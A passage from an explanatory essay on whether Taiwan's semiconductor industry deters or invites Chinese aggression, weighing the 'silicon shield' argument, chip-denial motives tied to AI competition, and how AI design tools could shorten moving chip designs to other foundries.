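The idea that chips protect Taiwan is called the "silicon shield". Asia Times traces the term to a 2000 article by the journalist Craig Addison, who argued that the United States would defend Taiwan's electronics industry as it had defended Kuwait's oil in 1991. In a later version, China will not attack because its own economy needs Taiwanese chips. Taiwanese officials resist moving the newest processes abroad partly because they take the idea seriously. Hsu (2022), a former Taiwanese legislator, argues that TSMC has to balance diversification with deterrence.

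Bloomberg's estimates give some support to the "silicon shield" argument, since China would lose nearly three times as large a share of its output as the United States in a blockade. But export controls have weakened this deterrent for AI, because China can't legally buy the best accelerators TSMC makes and would lose little if their production stopped. It would mainly lose the ordinary chips used in its phones, cars and exports.

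History does not show whether Taiwan's chip industry deters China from invading. China has not invaded since TSMC was founded in 1987, but it did not invade in the four decades before that either. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that people overstate the role of chips in decisions about Taiwan. This seems right, because China's claim to the island is political and much older than the industry.

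### Whether it invites one

The opposite fear is that China might attack to capture the factories. In 2021 the strategist Jared McKinney and a co-author proposed that Taiwan should threaten to destroy its chipmaking machinery if China invaded. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, explains that by 2021 both China and the United States depended on Taiwanese chips, so Beijing would lose chips it needed if Taiwan carried out the threat.

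Capturing Taiwan's chip factories makes little sense as a motive for war, because running them would require spare parts from ASML, chemicals from Japan, design software from America and thousands of engineers willing to work for the invader. The proposed threat to destroy the factories is therefore largely unnecessary, and the Council on Foreign Relations adds that it would help China sow distrust of the United States among Taiwanese people.

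Dependence can also harm Taiwan in a milder way. The Lowy Institute warns that other governments, including Washington, can use Taiwan's chip dominance as leverage against it. The 2026 tariff negotiations are stronger evidence for this warning than any military event is for the fear of capture.

### Whether a state might act early to deny chips to a rival

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that China might attack or blockade Taiwan to stop the supply of chips, even if it gained no working factories. Its leaders might do this if they came to believe that the United States was about to build AI that would give it a decisive advantage. They would also have a reason to act soon, because cutting off Taiwan will do less damage once Arizona can make and package enough accelerators. The new plants therefore make Taiwan safer in the long run but may make the years before they open more dangerous.

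The two researchers are cautious about how likely this is. They expect politics to remain the main influence on Beijing, and they note China's weak economy, doubts about its armed forces, and signs that its leaders care more about applying AI in industry than about reaching human-level AI first.

A blockade also cannot remove the chips that American companies already have. Epoch AI estimates that all the Ascend accelerators Huawei makes in 2026 have the computing power of about 860,000 H100s. Colossus 2 alone has more than that. At its 2026 rate, Huawei would need more than 20 years to match the world's stock at the end of 2025. A war would probably also cut off the foreign materials that Huawei's own suppliers use. By starting a war, China could stop the American lead from growing, but it would still be far behind.

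That calculation is less reassuring if leaders think the next generation of chips will decide the contest, or if they misjudge how close a rival is. The incentive is real, but it depends on both an extreme belief about AI and a high tolerance for risk. Bloomberg Economics considers war unlikely for now and rates a further rise in tension, short of a major crisis, as the most likely of its five scenarios.

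### Whether faster design makes it easier to change factories

A company worried about Taiwan could prepare a version of its chip for another foundry. Apple did this in 2015, when both Samsung and TSMC made its A9 phone processor. The architecture, the RTL, most of the verification and the software carry over. The company would have to redo or replace:

- the synthesis and physical design, using the new foundry's process design kit and logic cells
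- the circuits that connect to memory and other chips, which contain analogue parts tuned to one process
- the sign-off checks, the masks and the tests of finished silicon
- the packaging, if the new die has a different size or different connections

AI could shorten the first of these considerably and help with sign-off by working through timing reports. But, as in the *CHIA* experiment, changes that help in one process may not help in another, so an agent would have to optimise the design again with the new foundry's confidential data.

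If the redesign takes nine months and volume sales begin a year after tape-out, as they did for Rubin, the move takes 21 months. If AI cuts the redesign to three months, the move takes 15. Either way, the chips arrive too late to help in a blockade of less than a year, so a company would benefit only if it had prepared the second version beforehand. Cheaper design makes doing so more affordable, but the company would still have to pay for another set of masks and for test wafers, and it might have to accept a larger or slower chip if the second process is less dense.

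Moving a chip from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to its factories in Arizona is far simpler than moving it to Samsung or Intel. The process is essentially the same, so the customer can keep its layout and mainly has to qualify the chips from the new line. AI design tools help little here because there is little to redesign. They could help much more with a move to Samsung or Intel, but the customer would also need a foundry with good yield on large dies and spare capacity, and leading-edge capacity was short in 2026.
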